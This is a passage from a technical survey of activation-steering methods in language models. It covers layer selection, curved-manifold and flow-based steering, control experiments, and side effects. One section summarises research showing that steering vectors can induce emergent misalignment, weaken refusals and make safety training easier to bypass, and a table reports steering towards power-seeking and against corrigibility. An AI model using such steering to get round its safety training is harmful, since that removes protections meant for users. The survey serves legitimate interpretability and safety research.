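Much of that correlation comes from families where both numbers are close to zero. Among families with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Vector length may also contribute. Billa added each difference in means at its natural length, so some families may have barely responded partly because their vectors were short. In Gemma, the vector for continents had a length of 112, compared with 14 for odd and even numbers and 2 for natural and artificial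 things.

Steering at the middle layer, a common choice, had almost no effect on factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, where A_lin was zero for the first 16 of 26 layers. Adding a London-to-Paris vector at layer 13 left the completion of "Big Ben is located in" unchanged, but adding it at layer 22 made the model continue with "the heart of Paris, France". The trained network could already recover most answers about sequences, geography and arithmetic by the middle layer, which fits the regime where the answer is present but unreadable. It could not yet do so for analogies or word changes such as plurals.

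Billa compared several ways of picking the layer by the increase in the target's probability:

| Prompts | Best layer, by full search | Highest A_lin, last layer excluded | Always the second-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
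| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The last layer has to be excluded because the lens selected it for geography, although steering at that layer had almost no effect. Choosing a layer from the profile gave the best layer or came very close, but so did using the second-to-last layer. The profile may be mainly useful for showing which concepts are worth steering. Billa suggests abandoning the difference in means if A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer, and expects steering to be viable if it exceeds 0.1.

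Probe accuracy was a poor guide because the probes were over 93 percent accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. This casts some doubt on *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), which steers at a layer only if its vector classifies the fitting examples with an F1 score above 0.7. That test is stricter than Billa's because it uses the steering vector itself rather than the best possible classifier, but it still measures how well the vector detects the concept, not how well it steers. *TopoSteer* also chooses layers without steered runs. It scores them by how the differences between positive and negative examples are spread out.

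Billa repeated the analysis on five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with 23 of the concept families:

| Parameters | Average peak A_lin | Families with a peak above 0.1 | Average increase in target probability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.055 | 5 | 0.011 | 0.42 |
| 410 million | 0.075 | 6 | 0.038 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 7 | 0.022 | 0.68 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.111 | 9 | 0.030 | 0.86 |
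| 6.9 billion | 0.118 | 9 | 0.037 | 0.86 |

More concepts were readable in the larger models, and the profile predicted steering better in them. The steering effect was 3.4 times as strong in the 6.9-billion-parameter model as in the smallest one, but no stronger than in the 410-million-parameter model, so it did not grow steadily with size.

### Why tone may favour earlier layers

The profile works because part of any added vector passes straight along the residual stream to the output matrix. If that matrix turns the vector into a higher logit for "Paris", steering makes "Paris" more likely. The profile's main limitation is that it relies on the logit of one correct next token. A_lin is therefore undefined for behaviours without one, such as a formal tone, which might call for "therefore" in one sentence and a longer clause in the next. Billa tested the profile almost entirely on one-token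 answers. Billa suggests averaging the measure over the steps of an answer, or counting all the tokens that would fit the concept, but has tested neither systematically.

A vector for tone probably has to act through the later layers, which can turn a general tendency into different words depending on the context. A vector added near the end leaves little computation for this, and may only make a few typical words more likely everywhere. The same reasoning applies to multiple-choice tests of behaviour in which the letter for the desired answer varies between questions. Raising the logit of "A" does not help there, and the model needs later layers to match its new preference to the right letter.

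Layer sweeps give results consistent with this. For behaviours such as sycophancy and corrigibility, Raj's procedure chose layers 35 to 52 percent of the way through two Llama models and Mistral 7B, and 63 to 70 percent of the way through Qwen 2.5 7B. For single words such as "Paris", Wu, Zhao and Chen found the best results about 80 percent of the way through the Qwen3 models. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports better results from steering Llama 3.3 70B at 41 percent depth than at 62 percent, the depth at which the SAE that supplied the vectors was trained. The paper suggests that steering at the earlier layer left more computation to process the change, but acknowledges that choosing a layer for its better results could bias the findings.

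None of these studies compared tone with single-word answers in the same model at the same relative strength, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. It is still a reasonable way to narrow a sweep. A sweep for a particular word or fact can start with the last third of the layers, and a sweep for a tone or trait can start with the layers from about 35 to 70 percent depth.

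## Fitting a curved manifold and steering along it

A steering vector moves every activation in a straight line. When the values of a concept lie on a curve, the straight line between two of them can cross a region where the model's normal activations rarely fall. Researchers can instead fit the curve and steer along it, but this takes more data and usually requires knowing how the values are arranged.

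### Why a straight line can miss

Put the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so Monday and Thursday are 154.3 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies cos(77.1°) = 0.22 from the centre, or 22 percent of the radius. It is not near any day:

| Day | Distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, Wednesday | 0.81 |
| Monday, Thursday | 0.97 |
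| Friday, Sunday | 1.15 |
| Saturday | 1.22 |

Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, so the midpoint is almost as far from Tuesday as Monday is. The problem nearly disappears for short moves, since the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday lies 90 percent of the radius from the centre. It is worst for opposite values. With twelve months on a circle, the line from January to July passes through the centre, which is equally far from every month.

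In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), the retitled version of their paper on weekdays, Engels, Michaud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find these circles without specifying them in advance. Two features could describe a circle, but both would have to be active for most points on it. Because training penalises active features, the autoencoder tends to learn many features instead, each covering a short stretch of the circle. These features point in similar directions, so grouping the autoencoder's features by cosine similarity puts them in one cluster. The researchers reconstructed each activation from one cluster at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. They found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

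Engels and colleagues used two scores to help pick out irreducible clusters. The first is the least information that the two coordinates share under any rotation of the plane, and the second is the largest share of the points that fits in a thin band. By both scores, the weekday cluster was more likely to be irreducible than typical clusters. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use these circles for arithmetic with days and months.

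### Fitting the curve and moving along it

Wurgaft and colleagues turned this geometry into a steering method in May 2026. For weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure is:

1. Ask all 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?", with gaps of one to seven days, and record the activation at the last token of layer 28.
2. Reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to its 64 leading principal components.
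3. Average the reduced activations of all questions with the same correct answer. This gives seven centroids.
4. Give each centroid a coordinate u. For days and months, u is the centroid's angle in the plane of the first two components. For letters and ages, it is the value's place in the order.
5. Fit a cubic spline s(u), a chain of cubic curves that join smoothly and pass through every centroid. For days and months, the ends join to form a loop.
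6. Fit a second spline to the model's outputs. Average the output probabilities in the same way, with one extra entry for all other words, and take square roots before fitting.
7. Move from one day to another in 50 steps along the first spline. At each step, replace the 64 components with the point on the curve, keep the rest of the prompt's activation, and record the output, averaged over 16 prompts.

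The straight path and the curved path are

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the start and end centroids, and u₀ and u₁ are their coordinates. The straight path blends the activations themselves, while the curved path blends the coordinates and then looks up the activation.

The square roots in step 6 are called Hellinger coordinates. Probabilities sum to 1, so their square roots form a vector of length 1, and every possible output is a point on a sphere. The Hellinger distance between two outputs p and q is

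d(p, q) = |√p − √q| / √2

The distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no possible answer in common. The researchers fitted the second spline on a plane touching the sphere and mapped it back onto the sphere, so that squaring the coordinates of any point on the curve gives valid probabilities.

### How closely the outputs followed

Wurgaft and colleagues first checked whether distances along the activation curve match distances along the output curve, without any steering. They then steered and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. At each step, the distance from the steered output p to a natural output q on the curve is

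−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

and the total over the path, using the nearest q each time, is the path's output energy. Suppose the model's natural output for Monday gives Monday a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring day 0.1. A steered output of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the same days is only 0.02 away. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.46 away, because no natural output looks like that.

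In their last test, they worked backwards from outputs to activations. They chose a path along the output curve and used gradient-based optimisation, starting from the straight line, to find activations that would produce it. They then measured how well the activation curve matched these optimised activations, using an R² score where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
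|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight lines | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Output energy, curved steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Output energy, straight steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse test, path found from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse test, straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

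Output energy was 2.8 times lower on average along the curve. The reverse test is useful because its search began on the straight line and was not rewarded for staying near the activation curve. However, the path it found is far from a perfect match to that curve, especially for ages. The search could also change only 32 of the 64 components, which limited how far it could stray.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so by layer 28 the activation mostly reflects the word the model is about to write, and some similarity between activations and outputs is expected. Gupta and colleagues instead steered at layer 2, moving around the weekday ring in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, whereas steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change. They also measured how much a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28, and found that this effect dipped at seven points around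 the ring, one at each day.

Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, so that a late hour on Monday lies slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train. A push of the same length off the circle, based on the difference between late and early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

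If the points between the seven days have no meaning, the weekday spline adds little in practice, because its useful points are the centroids the researcher already computed in step 3. Inserting the Tuesday centroid should be enough to make the model answer "Tuesday".

### Surfaces instead of curves

Some concepts need two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this by placing unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", on a 5 × 5 grid and giving the model a sequence of 2,048 words generated by a random walk between neighbouring squares. With this much context, the model learns which words are neighbours, and its activations form a bent sheet that reflects the grid.

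The researchers fitted a thin-plate spline to the 25 centroids. This is the smoothest surface that passes through all of them, where smoothness means the smallest total bending,

∫ |∇²s|²

Here ∇²s collects the second derivatives of the surface, which are all zero where it is flat. Distances along the sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a 9 × 9 cylinder the figures were 0.99 and 0.81. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the model's prediction up or down the grid while leaving its column almost unchanged, and steering along the other moved it sideways. Straight-line steering made the prediction jump between distant squares. The model had learned this layout from the prompt alone, so the result does not depend on facts about days or months from its training. However, the researchers supplied each word's true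 grid position when they fitted the sheet.

They also tested a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Along the straight path, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination, whereas along the curve it drove up the hill. The reported correlation between activation distances and output distances was 0.996 along the curve and 0.06 along straight lines. This is weak evidence because the "outputs" were probabilities computed from the activation's distance to points on the activation curve, so the two were bound to be related.

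### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe these methods with metrics. A metric G is a rule for the length of a small step Δ, which may depend on where the step starts:

length of Δ = √(ΔᵀGΔ)

A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under that rule. Each metric gives a different steering path:

| Metric | Formula | What the shortest path does |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | G = I | Goes straight |
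| Density | G = I / (aρ(h) + b) | Stays where the model's activations are common |
| Pullback | G = JᵀgJ + εI | Makes the output follow a short path |

In the density metric, ρ(h) is high where natural activations are common, and a and b are positive constants. If a = 1, b = 0.01, and the density is 1 on the weekday circle and 0 elsewhere, the metric leaves distances along the circle almost unchanged and multiplies distances off it by 10. The arc from Monday to Thursday has an ordinary length of 2.69 and a length of about 2.7 under the metric. The straight line has an ordinary length of 1.95 but a length of almost 20 under the metric, so the shortest path under the metric follows the arc.

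In the pullback metric, J is the Jacobian from the activation to the output, and g measures distance between outputs. A step that leaves the output unchanged has almost zero length under this metric, however far it moves the activation. The small term εI keeps that length above zero.

The flat metric requires no knowledge of the model, the density metric requires a sample of activations, and the pullback metric requires running the rest of the network. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the last two give approximately the same path. Their evidence comes from the spline and the reverse search, since they did not compute shortest paths from the formulas.

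### Learning the geometry without labelled centroids

The spline needs a label for every prompt and a known order for the values. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (*Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, May 2026) need only a list of the possible answers. They train a small encoder network to map activations to points whose distances match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. The encoder's Jacobian replaces J in the pullback metric. An optimiser starts with 50 steps along the straight line and adjusts them to shorten the path under this metric.

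They used the same four tasks. Their energies are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so only comparisons within this table are meaningful:

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output energy, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Output energy, labelled spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Output energy, learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
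| Final probability of the target, line or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Final probability of the target, learned path | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The learned path always reached the target with the highest probability, but its outputs along the way were natural only for the two short lists of answers. For ages, it passed through 14 percent of the values in between, compared with 95 percent for the spline.

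Part of the 2.8-fold difference in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues may have come from straight-line steering erasing information about the prompt. Their straight-line steering replaced all 4,096 numbers of the activation, while their curved steering replaced only the 64 components and kept everything else from the prompt. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted both methods to the same 64 components, the advantage of the curve largely vanished.

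However, neither method steered well in that test. Only 29 percent of the weekday paths ended with the target as the model's top answer, and a day of the week was the top answer at no more than 5 percent of the steps. Two paths that barely affect the output will have similar energies whatever their shapes. It is unclear why the spline failed here when the same kind of edit had earlier moved the model smoothly through the days. Oozeer and colleagues call their model instruction-tuned in one place but name the base version in another, so the two groups may have steered different models.

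The learned path has an advantage because it replaces all 4,096 numbers, while the other paths replace 64 components. A fair comparison would use a straight line through all 4,096, which Oozeer and colleagues leave for later. On weekdays, they also computed the exact pullback metric, and the resulting paths differed from the encoder's by an average of 0.2 percent of the distance between the endpoints. They take this as evidence that the encoder is accurate. But both searches started from the same straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it. Curvature would then explain little of the gain on weekdays, a possibility that makes the straight-line comparison more important.

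### When the values in between are real

Numbers make a better test than weekdays because a value between two examples has a definite meaning. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The researchers could therefore treat its output as a belief about the mean and standard deviation, and compare that belief with the true values.

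They held the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700, and the activations formed a smooth curve. To move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to 500, they added half the difference between the mean activations of the 300 and 700 groups. The predicted mean rose, but the predictions also spread out far more widely than a standard deviation of 100. Steering along a spline through the groups moved the mean while keeping the spread much closer to 100. The unintended change in spread is a clearer fault in straight-line steering than reaching Wednesday at the wrong point along the path.

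Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with linear probes. Steering from 300 to 700 along a single probe direction again widened the spread of the predictions. Blending a family of probes, one for each mean, kept the spread steady only between about 300 and 500. The approach assumes that the researcher knows which quantity varies and can produce examples at many of its values. Sarfati and colleagues limit their conclusions to numerical settings and note that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language.

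Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied the geometry of another continuous value, the count in a task that involves breaking lines of text. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to a model's activations for character counts. The helix explained 69 percent of their variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 percent when the range extended to 300. Even a neat-looking curve may therefore be useless outside the range of the examples used to fit it.

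The same paper trained copies of the model in different ways and measured the error in where they broke lines:

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| The line-breaking task itself | 4.6 |
| Activations on an ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Activations on an evenly spaced straight line | 8.4 |

The helix was a better target than the straight line, which suggests that the curvature is of some use to the model. Training towards the helix raised the fit to that shape to 93 percent, compared with 73 percent for task training, but left larger errors.

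### Curved steering for behaviours

Traits such as power-seeking have no agreed list of values to put in order. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, published in March, need only examples with and without the behaviour. They use polynomial kernel PCA, which finds principal components after expanding each activation to include products of its numbers. The steps are:

1. Map the activations to a few of these nonlinear components, and average each group there.
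2. Take the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as the steering direction.
3. For each new token, map its activation to the same components, add the direction times the strength, and map the result back approximately.
4. Add back whatever the components had failed to capture of the original activation.

The step is straight in the new coordinates but is curved when mapped back, so activations in different places move in different directions and by different amounts. With polynomials of degree 1, the method reduces to steering with ordinary principal components.

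Raval and colleagues compared it with the difference in means on two small models. The first four rows give the rise in the probability of the behaviour on multiple-choice questions, in percentage points. The others give the rise in a judge's grade for free text, out of 100:

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi 3.5 mini, curved | Phi 3.5 mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
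| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

The curved method won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight on free text, where it lost four and tied one. The abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is therefore too strong. Using the same strength for both methods also doesn't make the comparison equal, because each direction has length 1 in its own space and the same strength can move the activation by very different distances. The straight vector's tiny effects on Phi could mean that it needed a higher strength.

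The paper's evidence for curvature has a similar weakness. Raval and colleagues divide the geodesic distance between two activations by the straight-line distance and treat ratios well above 1 as a sign of curvature. For Monday and Thursday on the circle, this ratio would be 2.69 / 1.95 = 1.38. But they measure the geodesic in the units of the activations and the straight line in the compressed space of a trained network. If that network halved every distance, the ratio would be 2 even for flat data.

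A simpler diagnostic from the same paper looks more promising. For each example in Llama, the researchers compared the size of the curved push with the distance to the example's opposite. The rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, the three behaviours where the curved method clearly did better in that model. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, where the method did worse, and between 0 and 0.14 for the other four behaviours. This pattern covers eight behaviours in one model, so it needs testing elsewhere.

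### Flows and rotations

Flow-based methods don't fit a manifold at all. They learn a velocity field, a function that gives the direction and speed of movement at each point, and follow it in small steps. The method in *Beyond Steering Vector* is called FLAS and computes

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

where v is the velocity field, c is a written description of the concept, N is the number of steps and T sets the overall strength. An ordinary steering vector is the special case where v is the same everywhere.

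More steps allow a more curved path. Suppose the velocity at (x, y) is (−y, x), which rotates every point around the origin, and T is 1.5. From (1, 0), a single step leads to (1, 1.5), at a distance of 1.8 from the origin, and three steps lead to (0.25, 1.38), at a distance of 1.4. The true path stays at a distance of 1 and ends at (0.07, 1.00).

The researchers trained the field on 16,000 AxBench concepts by raising the likelihood of answers that show each concept. Training needs no opposite examples, and the same field serves every concept, including new ones. On concepts absent from training, the field scored 1.02 out of 2 in Gemma 2 2B, where prompting scored 0.76, and 1.11 in Gemma 2 9B, where prompting scored 1.09. This is the strongest practical result for any of the curved methods because it covers free text and a wide range of concepts.

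It's harder to tell how much curvature contributed. In Gemma 2 2B, the score was 0.84 with one step, 0.97 with two, 1.02 with three and 1.02 with ten. A single step beat prompting, even though it moves each activation in a straight line, in a direction that depends on the token. Extra steps let the path curve, but they also add computation because the trained network runs more times. The velocity field for this model also has 98 million trained parameters, compared with 2,304 numbers in a fixed vector.

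Rotational methods assume that an activation's direction carries the concept and that its length should stay the same. To turn h by an angle θ towards a steering direction, they use

h′ = |h| (cos θ · a + sin θ · b)

where a is the direction of h, and b is the unit vector at right angles to a that points towards the steering direction. Turning (3, 0) by 30 degrees towards (0, 1) gives (2.6, 1.5), which still has length 3. *Beyond Steering Vector* classes Spherical Steering and Householder Pseudo-Rotation as methods of this kind, each using a single step and needing examples with and without the concept.

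A rotation follows a curve set by its formula rather than fitted to the data. It keeps the activation at a fixed distance from the origin, but the weekday circle is centred on the average weekday activation, which may be far from the origin. Rotating an activation towards "Thursday" may therefore not follow the circle. Keeping the length fixed may also bring little benefit by itself, judging by the experiments that rescaled activations after ordinary addition.

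### Checking whether a straight line is enough

Most of the evidence for curved steering comes from tasks about days, months, letters, ages, grids and numbers, where the layout is known and the model answers with a single token. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have not tested traits such as sycophancy, or longer outputs. Their straight and curved paths also share both endpoints, so the choice of path matters only for what happens in between. Someone who only wants the model to end up at Thursday has little reason to fit a curve.

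If intermediate values do matter, the cheapest check uses only stored activations. Compute a centroid c for each intermediate value and measure its distance from the straight line between the end centroids c₀ and c₁:

distance = |(c − c₀) − ((c − c₀)·w)w|

where w is the unit vector from c₀ to c₁. On the weekday circle, Tuesday lies 0.68 of a radius from the line between Monday and Thursday. If the distance is no larger than the random error in the centroid, there is no sign of a bend and a straight vector should do. The same check works for a trait if the researcher can collect examples at several levels, such as five degrees of politeness.

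If the centroids do bend away from the line, the next step is to check whether the fitted curve predicts centroids left out of the fit. Wurgaft and colleagues' splines pass through every centroid by design, so their perfect fit is not evidence that the curve is right. A better test is to fit the age spline without the centroids for ages 36 to 44, then measure whether those centroids lie closer to the spline or to a straight line across the gap.

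The final test is to steer on held-out prompts along the straight line, the spline, and a chain of short straight lines through neighbouring centroids. All three should replace the same components of the activation, to avoid the mismatch in the published comparisons. On the weekday circle, the chain stays at least 90 percent of the radius from the centre, so it may do nearly as well as the spline. If it does, the activation only has to pass through the centroids in the right order, and the smooth curve is unnecessary.

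## Controls, side effects and what a success shows

A steering vector can increase the target behaviour on held-out prompts even if it doesn't represent that behaviour. Any vector of the same size might have had that effect, or the vector might represent an accidental difference between the two sides of the contrast set. Researchers use control experiments to rule out these explanations, and separate tests to find out what else the vector changed.

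### Controls and what each rules out

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Adds a random vector of the same length at the same layer and tokens | Any push of that size would have worked |
| Rival concept | Adds a vector for a related concept, such as sadness when the target is joy | The vector stands for something broader, such as emotion in general |
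| Shuffled labels | Assigns the examples to the two sides at random, then repeats the whole fit and search | The procedure finds an effect even in meaningless data |
| Reversed sign | Subtracts the vector | Any disturbance raises the score |
| New prompts and formats | Tests the vector on other tasks and wordings | The vector works only on one kind of question |
| Prompting baseline | Asks for the behaviour in the prompt, without steering | Steering is unnecessary because a prompt does as well |

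A single random vector is a poor control because the effects of random vectors vary. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used eight random vectors for each model. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average effect. For example, if random vectors change a score by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a steering vector has to change it by more than 0.37. With enough test questions, a change of 0.1 could be clearly distinguishable from zero even though random vectors often produce changes that large.

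Random directions are also fairly easy to beat. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random vector, being spread evenly over all dimensions, lies mostly where they barely vary. A vector fitted on shuffled labels is a difference between averages of real activations, so it lies mostly in the high-variance directions, as a real steering vector often does. However, it is usually shorter than the real vector and has to be rescaled for a fair comparison. In the earlier example, where the true difference had length 3 and the variances summed to 45, a shuffled difference from 50 examples per side would typically have length 1, so the researcher would have to triple it. If the labels were meaningless, the real vector would outperform all of 99 shuffled vectors only about 1 percent of the time.

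The reversed-sign control, which subtracts the vector instead of adding it, takes little extra work. Kocielnik and colleagues built it into their main measure, the swing, which is the score with the vector added minus the score with it subtracted. If the score is 0.50 without steering and 0.60 with either sign, adding the vector appears to raise it by 0.10, but the swing is zero. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, found that steering to remove coding ability at the first layer improved coding, which they call confusing. A vector that works can also fail this test when the behaviour is already absent. For example, subtracting a wedding vector cannot reduce mentions of weddings in a model that never mentions them.

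New prompts are a harder test of a steering vector. Tan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that steering vectors still needed work before they could produce behaviours that generalise reliably. The prompting baseline mostly measures whether steering is better than simply asking for the behaviour. It also helps check the test itself, because if neither steering nor a direct request changes the score, the score may be measuring the wrong thing.

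### Loss of fluency and ability

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a forum post from November 2024, reported that steering vectors tended to make models perform worse, often very significantly. It criticized many papers for not measuring this damage or for measuring it in ways that understated it. For quick tests, it recommended running small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring the change in perplexity on good-quality text.

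Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

If steering lowers the average log-probability from −2.0 to −2.2, perplexity rises from 7.4 to 9.0. The steered model's uncertainty is then roughly that of a choice among nine equally likely tokens instead of seven.

Benchmark accuracy and perplexity can both miss damage. Suppose steering changes 10 percent of the answers on a 100-question benchmark. The measured change in accuracy then has a standard error of about 3 points, so a real loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. When perplexity is measured on existing text, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, so a steered model could predict that text well and still fall into a loop when it writes its own, as happened in some of Raj's free-text tests. Side-effect tests therefore need to include long answers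 from the steered model.

General benchmarks also won't reveal changes in other behaviours. *SteeringControl* (2025) includes separate datasets for secondary behaviours, each with fewer than 1,000 prompts. A researcher steering for honesty, for example, could check whether the model also became more sycophantic.

### Harmful behaviour outside the target

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

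In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 6,000 coding requests. They added the average difference between the two models' activations to the original model. They tested the steered model on two benchmarks of harmful requests covering 16 categories, most unrelated to code. They measured the share of requests that received an answer GPT-4o-mini judged both harmful and coherent.

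The original model scored close to zero. The steered model gave harmful, coherent answers in all 16 categories, at a higher overall rate than the fine-tuned model and with less stray code. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had a similar effect.

The rate of harmful answers rose with steering strength, then fell because the text became incoherent and no longer counted as harmful. A safety test at a single high strength could therefore make a vector look safer than it is at moderate strength.

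It is less clear how far the misalignment spread, because every test prompt asked for something harmful. The vector may mainly have weakened the model's tendency to refuse. A stronger test for emergent misalignment would check whether the steered model volunteers harmful answers to ordinary questions. The vector also came from a model trained on bad examples, so the study is not evidence that a vector for a formal tone, for example, would have the same effect.

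But vectors with ordinary targets can affect safety too. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that averaged vectors could make a model's safety training considerably easier or harder to bypass, depending on the behaviour. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) suggests that the part of a vector that weakens safety may be geometrically separable from the part that produces the behaviour, which would let researchers remove only the harmful part. Until that removal is routine, every vector is worth testing for safety. The test needs its own random-direction control, because random vectors also weakened refusals in earlier work cited by Cao, Lou and colleagues.

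### What a model reports and what it does

Many steering datasets contain questions to the model about itself. For agreeableness, for example, Bhattarai and Alhanai asked the model whether it would say a particular sentence. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a vector that changes such answers also changes what the model does.

They studied risk-taking in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the player decides how many cards to turn over, each of which may bring a gain or a loss. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the player decides how often to pump a balloon that may burst. For self-report, they used DOSPERT, a questionnaire on willingness to do risky things, and BFI-44, a broad personality questionnaire that they scored for a risk-taking profile. They put the games and questionnaires in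 separate prompts so that an answer to one could not influence the other.

They built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families:

- Task instructions, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible".
- The model's own choices. The researchers sorted game situations by how many cards the model was inclined to turn over, and contrasted the two ends.
- Descriptions of a risk-taking person, such as one who "seeks thrills and adventure".
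- Personality profiles that never mention risk.

The table gives the median swing, measured in standard deviations of the random-vector effects. A combination is one method tested on one model and one game.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour: combinations that beat the control | Behaviour: median swing | Self-report: median swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on BFI-44 |
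| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and personality profiles changed what the models reported but had no detectable effect on how they played. The reverse was true of vectors from the models' own choices, and raising the strength did not make either kind of vector affect both.

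Task instructions seemed to be the exception, but most of their effect on the games came from a shortcut. An instruction to take risks in the card game is also an instruction to pick a bigger number. Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for such shortcuts, mostly cues about quantity, and removed them from each steering vector:

v′ = v − Σᵢ (v·qᵢ)qᵢ

where the qᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the shortcut directions. The task-instruction vectors kept only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18 to 47 percent, and no longer beat the control at any strength. The own-choice vectors kept 74 percent. This is a rival-concept control of an especially useful kind, because it measures how much of the effect the rival explains.

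Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions for behaviour and self-report were close to perpendicular. When they took a vector that moved one and removed from it the directions that moved the other, the vector kept 92 to 102 percent of its effect. When they added one vector of each kind at the same time, both pushing towards risk or both away from it, the model's reports agreed with its play in 91 percent of cases. When they reversed the sign of the self-report vector, the model reported one attitude to risk and played according to the opposite one in 77 percent of cases.

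A questionnaire therefore can't validate a vector that is meant to change behaviour. The own-choice vectors shouldn't be read as a general taste for risk either, because they kept only 7 percent of their effect when the researchers moved them from one game to the other. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that human risk-taking also varies between domains, and that a general factor explains only part of it. It is unclear whether the gap between report and behaviour would be as large for other traits, in larger models, or in long tasks where the model acts through tools.

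### One direction, four tasks

Even if a vector passes all these tests, the model may not represent the concept along that direction, as the two experiments that Hewitt published in November 2026 show.

In the first, Hewitt trained a single direction v together with four strengths. Adding α₁v made the model perform one task, such as answering with negative sentiment, and none of the other three. Adding α₂v made it perform only the second task, and so on. One way to write such an objective is

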